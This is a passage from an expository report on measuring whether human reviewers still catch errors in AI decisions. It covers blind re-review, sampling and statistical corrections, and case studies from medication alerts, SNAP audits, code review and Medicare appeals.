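Review time is most informative when it is very short. Someone who approves a 40-page file in four seconds has not read it, but someone who takes ten minutes may have spent part of that time on something else. Claude Code's traces can separate the time an action spent waiting for permission from the time it took to run, but they don't show how much of the wait the reviewer spent reading. The share of files that reviewers open limits the catch rate. If they open only 60% of the files that contain errors, and never reject a file unopened, they can catch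 at most 60% of the errors and may catch far fewer.

Written comments are better evidence that someone engaged with the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) tracked them in 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI. It compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026, covering 54,000 to 162,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into the projects per quarter. A pull request counted as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. The study grouped separately 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter.

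| Pull requests | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

For ordinary pull requests without detected AI use, the share that someone reviewed barely changed, but comments per line fell by more than half. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reduced attention. Their method misses much AI use, so some of the code in the top row probably also came from AI. AI-assisted work has a lower review rate when the researchers pool all pull requests, but not when they average across repositories weighted by number of contributors. Among repositories active throughout the study, the June 2026 review rate for high-volume accounts was 44%, not 20%.

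The size of the drop in review comments also depends on the denominator. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request in the top row grew from about 370 changed lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026. Reviewers left roughly 1.45 comments on each one at the start of that period and 1.1 at the end. Comments therefore fell by about a quarter per pull request, but by more than half per line. The decline is still a reason for concern, because larger changes ought to need more discussion. But the line counts include automatically generated files and copied libraries, which a careful reviewer may skip.

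The study did not measure how many of the changes were wrong, so fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved. Bodkin and colleagues caution that neither stable nor falling figures prove whether a team understands its software. In their fictional example, a team's pull requests were all reviewed at normal speed and its automated tests all passed, but the team leader believed that the software left unfinished experiments out of a ranking when it actually gave them partial scores.

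These signs can't give a catch rate because they don't show which decisions were wrong. A reviewer can spend half an hour on a change, leave five comments about variable names and miss the security flaw. The signs are more useful for deciding where to look. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors use them to select work to examine, while choosing some of it at random so that the results can show a trend.

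## Measuring errors by blind re-review

To find out which decisions were wrong, someone has to judge a sample of them again. In a *blind re-review*, that person sees neither the AI's answer nor the first reviewer's verdict. A re-reviewer who knows that the model recommended a loan and that an underwriter approved it will be inclined to agree, and errors that all three make are not counted.

Hospitals have re-reviewed decisions for many years, though seldom blind. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, excessive doses and drugs that interact badly, and doctors can dismiss most of these warnings. The software in the studies below follows fixed rules and is not AI in the modern sense, but the arithmetic is the same. Each warning is a decision by the software, and dismissing it is an override. E is the share of warnings that were needless, C is the share of needless warnings that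 doctors dismiss, and M is the share of useful warnings that they dismiss. In this field a high M is the danger, because dismissing a useful warning may harm a patient.

### Writing the standard

The organization should write down what counts as an error before it draws any cases, because the definition can greatly change the result. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) had two pharmacists judge 307 dismissed warnings from two Saudi hospitals. The pharmacists found that 80% of the warnings followed the software's rules, and that doctors were right to dismiss 79% of them given the patient's circumstances. The error rate is therefore 20% if an error means a warning that breaks the software's rules, but 79% if it means a warning that the doctor was right to dismiss.

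The standard must also specify how much a good decision requires. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined 496 dismissed warnings about drug interactions at primary care practices in Boston and judged 68.2% of the dismissals appropriate. They then checked the patients' charts and found that prescribers had done what they promised when they dismissed the warning, such as ordering a blood test, in 214 cases. A standard that required this follow-up would have accepted only 43% of the dismissals.

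Re-reviewers also need a rule about which evidence they can use. To judge whether a decision was right given the file at the time, they should not see anything that arrived later. To judge whether it was right in fact, they may have to gather new information, and they will find some errors that no reviewer could have caught from the original file.

Grading errors by severity keeps a fall in trivial errors from hiding a rise in serious ones. A lender might use three grades: errors that would not change the outcome, errors it can correct at some cost, and errors that do lasting harm to the applicant or the lender. It should report an error rate for each grade.

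A pilot shows whether reviewers can apply the standard consistently. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, tested their criteria on 50 randomly chosen overrides and revised them until the clinicians agreed on more than 90%. The criteria should then stay fixed, because if they change partway through the main sample, the judgments made before and after the change can't be compared.

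### Sampling approvals as well as overrides

Approved and overridden decisions need separate random samples. Overrides are usually rare, so a single random sample would contain few of them. A sample of overrides alone would contain none of the errors that reviewers missed.

At a hypothetical company, reviewers handle 100,000 AI decisions in a quarter and override 4,560 of them. The company re-reviews 600 of the overrides and 2,000 of the approvals.

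| | All decisions | Re-reviewed | AI was wrong | Estimated AI errors in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 4,560 | 600 | 100 | 760 |
| Approved | 95,440 | 2,000 | 89 | 4,247 |

Each re-reviewed override stands for 7.6 decisions and each re-reviewed approval for about 47.7, and multiplying by these weights gives the last column. The rates follow from it:

E = (760 + 4,247) ÷ 100,000 = 5.0%

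C = 760 ÷ 5,007 = 15.2%

M = (4,560 − 760) ÷ (100,000 − 5,007) = 4.0%

These are the rates from the earlier example of eroded scrutiny. An analyst who forgot the weights would count 189 errors in 2,600 cases, 100 of them caught. The analyst would then report an error rate of 7.3% and a catch rate of 53%, and would miss the erosion.

Separate samples also give a more precise catch rate for the same number of reviews. With these numbers, the 95% interval is about 12% to 19%. A single random sample of 2,600 decisions would include only about 20 caught errors, and the interval would be about 9% to 21%. Both designs estimate E with nearly the same precision.

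Slight and colleagues sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. Their 68.2% therefore estimates how often these prescribers were justified when they overrode a warning. It cannot be used to calculate E, C or M, even for these prescribers, because nobody examined the warnings they accepted.

If the 68.2% figure applies to all prescribers at these practices, who dismissed 60.2% of such warnings, then 41% of all such warnings were needless and dismissed, and 19% were useful and dismissed. The other 40% were accepted, and the error rates depend on how many of those were useful. If all of them were, prescribers dismissed every needless warning and about a third of the useful ones. If none were, prescribers dismissed about half of the needless warnings and every useful one.

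In a study of warnings about drugs and kidney function, Cho and colleagues partly tested whether heavy overriders are typical. They sampled separately from prescribers with high and lower override rates and judged 28.4% and 31.6% of the dismissals appropriate, respectively. This similarity offers limited reassurance because the "low" group still dismissed 79% of its warnings. The study also excluded prescribers who had seen 20 or fewer warnings in three years, and they made up 93% of those who had seen any.

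Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, sampled 200 warnings that doctors had dismissed and 182 that they had apparently accepted in an emergency department in Seoul. They judged 28 of the 382 (7.3%) clinically relevant. Sampling both groups makes it possible to estimate all three rates, at least for the sample. Doctors dismissed 340 of the 354 needless warnings, so C was 96%, and 15 of the 28 relevant ones, so M was 54%. The error rate (92.7%) and the override rate (92.9%) were nearly equal, even though doctors had dismissed more than half of the relevant warnings.

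Those figures depend on a correction the researchers made by reading the charts. The software logged a warning as accepted if the doctor withdrew the prescription, but many doctors ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. At least 155 of the 182 "accepted" warnings were overrides. Without the correction, doctors appeared to dismiss 53% of the needless warnings and 50% of the relevant ones, as if they could not tell them apart.

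The Seoul percentages do not describe the whole department. Park and colleagues took up to ten dismissed and ten accepted warnings for each of 20 frequently overridden drugs, regardless of how many warnings each drug had generated, and did not weight the results. The estimate of M is based on only 28 relevant warnings, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

### Hiding the answer and settling disagreements

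Hiding the AI's answer is easy when the decision is a choice from a short list. With a loan application, for example, the re-reviewer makes a decision from the application as it stood when the AI scored it, and someone else compares that decision with the AI's. A mismatch does not prove that the AI was wrong, because both answers may meet the standard, so a third person has to examine it.

When the AI's output is a letter or a piece of code, the re-reviewer has to see it to judge it. The organization can still hide who wrote it and what the first reviewer decided, and can mix in work by people. It should show the AI's original version without the first reviewer's edits or comments, because those would reveal the first reviewer's decision.

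The medication studies by Slight, Cho and Alsaidan and their colleagues fell well short of blind review. They sampled only dismissed warnings, so the reviewers knew the prescriber's decision before they opened a chart. Cho's reviewers also looked in the records for evidence to support the reason each prescriber had given. They did not know any individual's override rate, but they knew they might be judging frequent overriders. They accepted only 29% of the dismissals, which does not suggest leniency, but without a blinded comparison it is impossible to say how much this knowledge affected them.

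Two people should judge every sampled case independently, and an adjudicator should settle their disagreements without knowing who gave which answer. To save effort, Slight and colleagues had a second reviewer read only 80 of 338 charts. That is enough to estimate how often two reviewers agree, but it leaves most of the first reviewer's mistakes in the results.

The usual measure of agreement between reviewers is *kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 23 alert studies, found kappas from 0.79 to 0.97 among the studies that reported one. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from different kinds of warning, but some may come from different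 criteria, and kappa can be high even when both reviewers are faithfully applying a bad criterion.

The judges in Seoul agreed much less, with a kappa of 0.47 on whether a warning was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor had responded well. Kappa is often low when nearly every case belongs in one category. Two reviewers who each called 7.3% of warnings relevant, with a kappa of 0.47, would agree on about 93% of cases. But each would confirm only about half of the warnings the other called relevant, and those warnings determine M.

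### How many cases to re-review

Estimating a low error rate precisely takes a lot of cases. For a simple random sample, the number needed to put E within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × E × (1 − E) ÷ d²

Putting a 2% error rate within half a point either way takes about 3,000 cases. An organization that wants to know whether its error rate has fallen from 2% to 1% needs about 2,300 in each period. (This and the next calculation assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change.)

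The catch rate is harder to measure because it can be measured only on cases where the AI made an error. Telling a 60% catch rate from a 40% one takes about 97 errors in each period. At a 2% error rate, re-reviewers would have to read about 4,850 random cases to find that many. If the AI improved and its error rate fell to 1%, they would have to read 9,700. Sampling overrides separately reduces the total, but re-reviewers must still read many approvals to find the errors among them.

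Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 decisions still leaves an error rate as high as 1% possible, because at that rate about one such sample in twenty would contain no errors. For any reasonably large sample with no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives the upper limit. A company that approved 100,000 decisions and found nothing wrong in a random 300 of them could still have missed about 1,000 errors.

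These figures hold only for the sampling plan used to calculate them. In their pilot, Alsaidan and colleagues judged 59% of dismissals appropriate, so they calculated that 307 cases would give a margin of about 5.5 points. They then divided the 307 cases among ten types of warning, with roughly equal numbers for most types. Warnings about duplicate drugs made up 79% of all dismissals in the hospitals but only 37 of the sampled cases. Weighting each type by its share of dismissals would raise their estimate of appropriate dismissals from 79% to about 87%. It would also widen the margin to about nine points, because those 37 cases would carry most of the weight.

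### When the re-reviewers are wrong

Re-reviewers make mistakes too, and when the AI is rarely wrong their mistakes can outnumber its own. Suppose they detect 90% of the AI's errors and wrongly fault 3% of its correct decisions. The error rate they report is then

Measured E = 0.90 × E + 0.03 × (1 − E)

The table shows what happens if the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1% while the first reviewers still catch 60% of errors and override 1% of correct decisions.

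| | True, before | Measured, before | True, after | Measured, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (E) | 5% | 7.35% | 1% | 3.87% |
| Catch rate (C) | 60% | 37% | 60% | 15% |
| Mistaken-override rate (M) | 1% | 1.3% | 1% | 1.1% |

The catch rate never changed, but it appears to have fallen sharply. Once the AI has improved, about three-quarters of the "errors" that re-reviewers report are sound decisions. The first reviewers rightly approved nearly all of these, and the re-review counts each approval as a missed error. A manager with these figures would conclude that the AI had improved by about half and that the review team had stopped paying attention, and might discipline people who had done nothing wrong.

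Having two reviewers and an adjudicator helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. If each has the accuracy assumed above and the majority decides, they detect 97% of errors and wrongly fault about 0.3% of correct decisions. The measured catch rate would then fall from 57% to 47%, which is still misleading but much less alarming. In practice, reviewers tend to get the same difficult cases wrong, so the benefit is smaller.

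Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they use the Rogan–Gladen correction. Let S be the share of real errors that re-reviewers detect and F the share of correct decisions that they wrongly fault. Then

E = (measured E − F) ÷ (S − F)

With the figures above, (3.87% − 3%) ÷ (90% − 3%) gives the true rate of 1%. To correct C and M, the analyst applies the formula separately to the overridden and approved samples, then weights the results as before.

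The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of S and F. If the measured rate is 3.87% and F is really 3%, an analyst who sets F at 2% gets a corrected error rate of 2.1%, more than twice the true rate. An analyst who sets F at 4% gets a negative rate. Estimating a 3% F to within half a point takes about 4,500 decisions already known to be correct, which is more work than many organizations put into the re-review itself. To estimate S, an organization can plant known errors among the sampled cases, but these may be easier to spot than natural ones.

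The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With 3,000 cases and a 1% error rate, the margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points if the re-reviewers are perfect, but about 0.8 after correcting for the imperfect re-reviewers, even if S and F are known exactly.

Finally, using a single pair of values for S and F assumes that re-reviewers are equally accurate on approved and overridden decisions, and in both periods. Overridden decisions are probably more ambiguous on average, so F may be higher among them. An organization with the resources should estimate S and F separately for each group. Otherwise, it should recalculate C over a plausible range of values for S and F and check whether the decline still appears.

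### Pressure on re-reviewers in the US food program

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the US buy food, has re-reviewed its own decisions for decades. State caseworkers make most of these decisions, and there is no override rate to compare with the error rate, but the program shows how re-reviews can be affected when money depends on the results.

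*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how the government measures SNAP payment errors. Each month, state officials draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and work out what each should have received. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then re-reviews some of these cases. The payment error rate is the money overpaid and underpaid as a share of all benefits, leaving out errors below a set dollar amount.

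In an audit of this system published in September 2015, USDA's inspector general found that all eight states it visited used private consultants, committees or both to reduce the errors their auditors had found. Under the consultants' approach, reviewers gave extra scrutiny only to cases in which they had found an error. In one case, a reviewer had found that a household received $164 too much. On a consultant's advice, the state averaged the household's child support over a longer period than usual and asked about childcare costs the household had never reported, which reduced the error to $84.

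Re-reviewing only the cases marked wrong biases the error count downward, even if every reviewer is honest, because it can remove errors but can't add any that the first review missed. Sending disagreements between two independent reviewers to an adjudicator avoids this bias, because the adjudicator can rule either way.

In the seven states that hired consultants, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before they were hired to the year after. In Wisconsin it fell from 7.38% to 1.11%. USDA objected that the auditors had not documented other possible causes. The auditors replied that they had found no signs that training or better computer systems explained the sudden drops. States may also have hired consultants after unusually bad years, and the rate would then have fallen somewhat anyway. But the case files show reviewers working to make errors disappear, and that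 evidence does not depend on the before-and-after comparison.

USDA's own re-review should have caught the problem. In the 2011 fiscal year, its reviewers disagreed with only 129 of the 20,022 state findings they checked, or 0.6%. The inspector general's staff took a random sample of 60 and faulted 27. In ten of these, the state's finding was wrong. The remaining problems were missing documents and unresolved contradictions.

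The federal reviewers were not blind, since they started from the state's conclusion and usually saw only the part of the file the state had sent. One supervisor told the auditors that managers expected staff to accept a state's finding unless something in the file proved it wrong. Supervisors in three regions also mentioned deadlines. A very low rate of disagreement between two levels of review, like a low override rate, can therefore mean either that the first decisions were mostly right or that the reviewers missed errors.

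The audit led to further checks. USDA's *SNAP QC Update*, an internal briefing, concluded that "unacceptable bias is present" in the process. The department found problems with the data in 42 of 53 state agencies. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* explains that the department could not calculate a national rate for 2015, and it reported none for 2016 either. The next reported rate, for 2017, was 6.3%, up from 3.66% for 2014. USDA (2018) attributed the rise largely to better measurement rather than to more errors.

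The lowest reported error rates were among the least trustworthy. According to Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA*, eight states reported a rate of 1.16% or less in 2014. Seven had been clients of the same consulting firm, and USDA later found problems in all eight. The audit led to an investigation in which the Department of Justice pursued the firm and several states for submitting false data. By August 2021, nine settlements had totaled more than $67 million, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021).

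The inspector general wanted USDA or an independent third party, rather than the states, to review the cases. USDA agreed to look into this but cited an Urban Institute study that found no strong evidence that the error rates would differ and put the extra cost to the federal government at 16%. The auditors pointed out that the study dated from 1989, before states began hiring consultants. States still carry out the first review.

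Under a 2025 law, states with a SNAP error rate of 6% or more will have to pay between 5% and 15% of their residents' benefits, starting as early as October 2027 in most cases. USDA (2026) put the national rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62%. The law also gives some states a reason to report a high rate, because those at or above 13.34% can delay the payments by at least a year, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026). The Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Maryland GOP Calls for Probe of SNAP Error Allegations* (2026) reports that whistleblowers alleged Maryland officials had planned to keep the rate high, and that the state's human services department denied giving any such directive.

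A company creates the same temptation on a smaller scale if it ties its review team's pay to the measured error rate or lets the team that built the AI choose the re-reviewers. Re-reviewers should report to someone who gains nothing from a high or low error rate.

### Drifting standards

An error rate can also change because the standard for counting errors changes. SNAP does not count errors below a dollar threshold, which was $25 for much of the period before 2012. It rose to $50 in 2012, fell to $37 in 2014, and then rose to $38 in 2015 and $56 by 2024. Some of the later increases only kept pace with prices, but doubling the threshold in 2012 removed errors between $25 and $50 from the count without making any payment more accurate. The national error rate for 2013 was the lowest in the program's history, and the inspector general listed the higher threshold among the reasons.

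Re-reviewers' standards can also drift even when the written standard stays the same, as they grow stricter or more lenient or come to accept the AI's habits as normal. An organization can test for this by including a fixed set of old cases in each new batch without marking them as old. If re-reviewers faulted 5% of these cases last year and fault 3% of them now, they have become more lenient, which probably explains part of any fall in the AI's measured error rate. When the written standard has to change, re-reviewers should judge one batch under both versions so that the analyst can separate the effect of the new wording from a real change in the AI.

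### Cost and access to files

States re-review about 50,000 SNAP cases a year, and USDA re-reviews about half of those. Few organizations need a program that large, but even a modest one takes a lot of time. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers took less than five minutes to check a case for income errors and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. If two people each checked the same 3,000 cases at 7.5 minutes per case, they would spend a total of 750 hours, not counting adjudication.

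Quick checks also miss more errors. In the simulations, Chohlas-Wood assumed that a ten-minute check of one part of a case had only a 50% chance of finding and correcting the errors there. Correcting for re-reviewers' mistakes matters even more when they are that unreliable. Organizations can save money by re-reviewing a smaller share of low-risk cases and weighting the results, or by using AI systems as additional re-reviewers. Appeals and reversals cost even less to use, but many errors never lead to one.

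Privacy rules can prevent re-reviewers from seeing some cases. Slight and colleagues had to exclude patients who had refused to let researchers use their records. When the Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit examined errors in the state's SNAP program, federal law barred the agency running the program from sharing applicants' material, so the auditors relied on the agency's documents and interviews with officials. Removing names before re-review helps in some fields, but a re-reviewer who has to confirm a household's income may need to know whose income it is.

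Re-reviewers should report the cases they could not judge. Alsaidan and colleagues could not open the records for eight of the 100 warnings in their pilot, and they judged 54 of the other 92 dismissals (59%) appropriate. Depending on what the eight records contained, the true figure for all 100 was between 54% and 62%. If re-reviewers can open 92% of cases one year and 70% the next, that range becomes far too wide to show whether a small change in the error rate is real.

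## Measuring errors by following outcomes

Re-reviewers take time and make mistakes of their own. In *outcome follow-up*, an organization instead judges a decision by what happened later, such as whether a borrower defaulted, a biopsy confirmed a diagnosis, or a programmer reversed a code change. This works best when the outcome comes soon, somebody reliably records it, and it depends mainly on whether the decision was right. Few decisions about people or software meet all three conditions. Forecasts of the next day's electricity demand do, and the actual demand becomes known whether or not an operator overrode the forecast.

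### Delay, unnoticed errors and other causes

A loan can take years to default, so recent loans look safer than old ones. Suppose 4% of a lender's loans eventually default, and a quarter of those default in the first year. Loans made a year ago would show a default rate of 1%, compared with 4% for the oldest loans, even if the AI had never changed. To avoid this, the lender should group loans by the month of the decision, follow every group for the same length of time, and compare each group's default rate with the override rate for that month. The lender then has to wait a year for a twelve-month default rate, and may have replaced the model by then.

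Many errors never lead to a recorded event. People wrongly refused a benefit may not know that they qualified, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. A count of known errors is therefore usually too low, and it depends on how hard people look. When reviewers stop checking, the count can fall if they are also the people who would normally discover errors later.

Outcomes also have causes other than the decision. A borrower with an excellent application may lose their job and default, and a relative may repay a loan that the lender should have refused. A lender that expects 5% of sound loans to default cannot count every default as an AI error. It can check whether groups of loans default more often than the AI predicted, or have someone read the files of defaulted loans for warning signs that were present when the decision was made. Defaults rise in a recession whatever the AI does,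 so the lender also needs to compare these loans with similar ones that people handled without it.

### When the decision hides the outcome

The hardest obstacle is *selective labels*, which means that the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. When a bank refuses a loan or a programmer rejects a command, no one can observe whether the borrower would have defaulted or what the command would have done. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a closely related problem, *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

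At a bank where an AI recommends and a person decides, the bank sees the outcome in only two of the four possible situations.

| AI recommends | Reviewer decides | Does the bank learn whether the borrower would repay? |
|---|---|---|
| Lend | Lend | Yes |
| Lend | Refuse (override) | No |
| Refuse | Refuse | No |
| Refuse | Lend (override) | Yes |

The bank can identify the bad loans that its reviewers approved, but it cannot tell whether the reviewers were right to refuse a loan the AI had recommended, or whether the AI was right about the applicants they both rejected.

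Visible outcomes therefore reflect the reviewers' work as well as the AI's. In the earlier example of eroded scrutiny, the AI is wrong 5% of the time throughout, while the reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 15.2%. If outcomes are visible only for decisions that reviewers approved, and every error eventually shows, the share of bad outcomes rises from 2.1% to 4.4%. An analyst who mistook this share for the AI's error rate would wrongly conclude that the error rate had roughly doubled.

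Statisticians often deal with missing outcomes by giving extra weight to the observed cases that most resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the researcher has all the relevant information. If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, there are no approved applicants of that kind to weight more heavily. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes another problem, which arises when the decision-maker has information that is missing from the records. A judge may detain a defendant who makes threats in court and release one who looks the same on paper, so the released defendant's behavior is a poor guide to what the detained one would have done.

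### Code review at one company

Software suits outcome follow-up because developers keep a detailed history of their changes and often reverse the bad ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month, and by then it labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

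| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests only because the total grew so much.

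Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and individual developers' revert rates did not rise when they adopted AI. Both should have risen if lighter review had let much more bad code through. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. These results support the earned-trust explanation, that reviewers may have said less because there was less to fix. People also still checked the AI's work. After the June 2025 announcement, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments.

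But automated reviewers covered most of the code by the end, so they may have caught errors that human reviewers would once have caught. In that case the final code could be as good as before even if the AI's first drafts were worse.

When output is growing, the revert measure also understates the share of changes that developers later reverse. He and colleagues counted the share of pull requests that were themselves reversals, not the share that developers later reversed. Suppose developers reverse 2% of 1,000 changes a month after making them, and monthly volume has grown to 1,250 by then. Those 20 reversals make up only 1.6% of the new month's pull requests. The distortion is small if developers reverse bad changes within days, and larger if they take months. The researchers acknowledge this effect.

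Reverts also miss slow and hidden defects. A security flaw may cause no trouble until someone exploits it, and code that is hard to maintain causes delays rather than reverts. Developers also often fix a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new AI-written ones. They concluded that quality had not dropped suddenly, but they could not rule out harm that appears more slowly.

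The study's closest measure to an override rate is the share of pull requests that never merged, which rose from 9% to 15%. Some of that rise may be due to authors abandoning their own work rather than reviewers rejecting it. Still, comments and rejections can move in opposite directions, so a company that tracked only one would miss changes in the other.

A stronger test would link each reversal, outage and security fix to the change that caused it, and follow every change for the same period, perhaps six months. Blind re-review of a random sample of changes would help find defects that have not yet caused problems.

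### Appeals and the people who never appeal

When an organization refuses people something, their appeals are an easy source of data on outcomes. Suppose it refuses 10,000 applications, 10% of the applicants appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. If the appeal rulings are correct, 800 of those refusals were wrong and 200 were right. The appeals don't show how many of the other 9,000 refusals were wrong, so the error rate among all refusals could be anywhere from 8%, if none were, to 98%, if all were.

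In general, if a is the share of refusals that people appeal and v is the share of appeals that succeed, then

Lowest possible error rate = a × v

Highest possible error rate = a × v + (1 − a)

The width of the range is 1 − a, the share of people who did not appeal, so a higher success rate does not narrow it. The range also covers only refusals. People rarely appeal an approval they did not deserve, so appeals cannot give an error rate for all decisions.

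Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health program for older and disabled people, shows how wide the range is in practice. Its insurers require *prior authorization*, or approval before treatment, for many services. Some use AI in these reviews, but the published figures do not separate AI decisions from human ones. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

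The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services looked at care after a hospital stay. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for two more expensive kinds of care. The last two columns of the table come from the formulas above.

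| Denied requests for | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Appeals of skilled nursing denials succeeded far more often than appeals of long-term hospital care denials. But the lowest possible error rates for the two kinds of denial are only four percentage points apart, because people appealed the hospital denials twice as often. Either kind could have the higher error rate.

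A random sample can show where in such a range the error rate falls. In 2022 the inspector general published a review of denials made by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2019. According to APTA (2022), the physical therapists' association, experts examined a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials. AHA's *OIG Medicare Advantage coverage denials raise health care access concerns* (2022), from the hospitals' association, reports that 13% of the coverage denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. In 2019 patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of prior authorization denials across the program and won more than 80% of those appeals. Those figures alone are consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 6% to 99%. Treating the 80% as typical of all denials would have overestimated the error rate about sixfold.

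Even the lower limit can be too high, because some successful appeals do not reveal an error. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, so the denial may have been correct given the information the insurer had. KFF also suggests that some Medicare Advantage insurers may reverse denials to protect their quality ratings. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's rating. An organization that uses appeals to measure errors should record whether each reversal rested on new evidence, and count only the others as errors.

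Appeals can also mislead when used to track changes in errors over time. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If 80% of appeals succeeded in both years, this increase would raise proven errors from 6% to about 9% of denials, even if insurers decided exactly as before.

Newer figures are harder to use. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of appealed denials. Federal rules for these new reports do not require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate the limits from the reports alone. The figures also cover fewer insurers and are weighted by enrollment, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real change.

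### Letting a random few cases proceed

The most direct remedy for selective labels is to let some of the hidden outcomes happen. Suppose a lender's reviewers override 1,000 AI recommendations to make small loans in a year. The lender could proceed as follows:

1. Decide in advance which loans are small enough that it can afford to lose the money.
2. Let the reviewer decide each case as usual.
3. Choose 10% of the refused loans at random after the decision, so that reviewers cannot treat those cases differently, and make the loans anyway.
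4. Follow these 100 borrowers for as long as the others, and count each of them as ten when estimating results for all 1,000.

If 20 of the 100 default, about 200 of the 1,000 would have defaulted, with a margin of roughly 80 either way. If the lender loses money on any group in which more than 8% default, its reviewers were right to refuse these loans as a group, even though about 800 of the borrowers would have repaid. To measure how often the AI wrongly rejects applicants, the lender would also have to lend to a few randomly chosen people whom both the AI and the reviewer turned down.

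An organization should do this only where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and preferably where the random choice can only help the person affected. An insurer could pay a few doubtful small claims, for example, but a hospital should not release a dangerous patient to see what happens. The results apply only to the kinds of cases that were eligible, and reviewers may behave differently when more is at stake. For coding agents, the organization can test many more rejected commands by running them in an isolated copy of the system, though the copy will not show every effect on customers or other systems.

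### Comparing reviewers with similar caseloads

Courts cannot release defendants at random to test a risk score, but many assign cases to judges more or less by chance. The judges then see similar mixes of defendants but release different shares of them, so researchers can use a lenient judge's cases to observe outcomes for the kinds of defendants a strict judge would detain.

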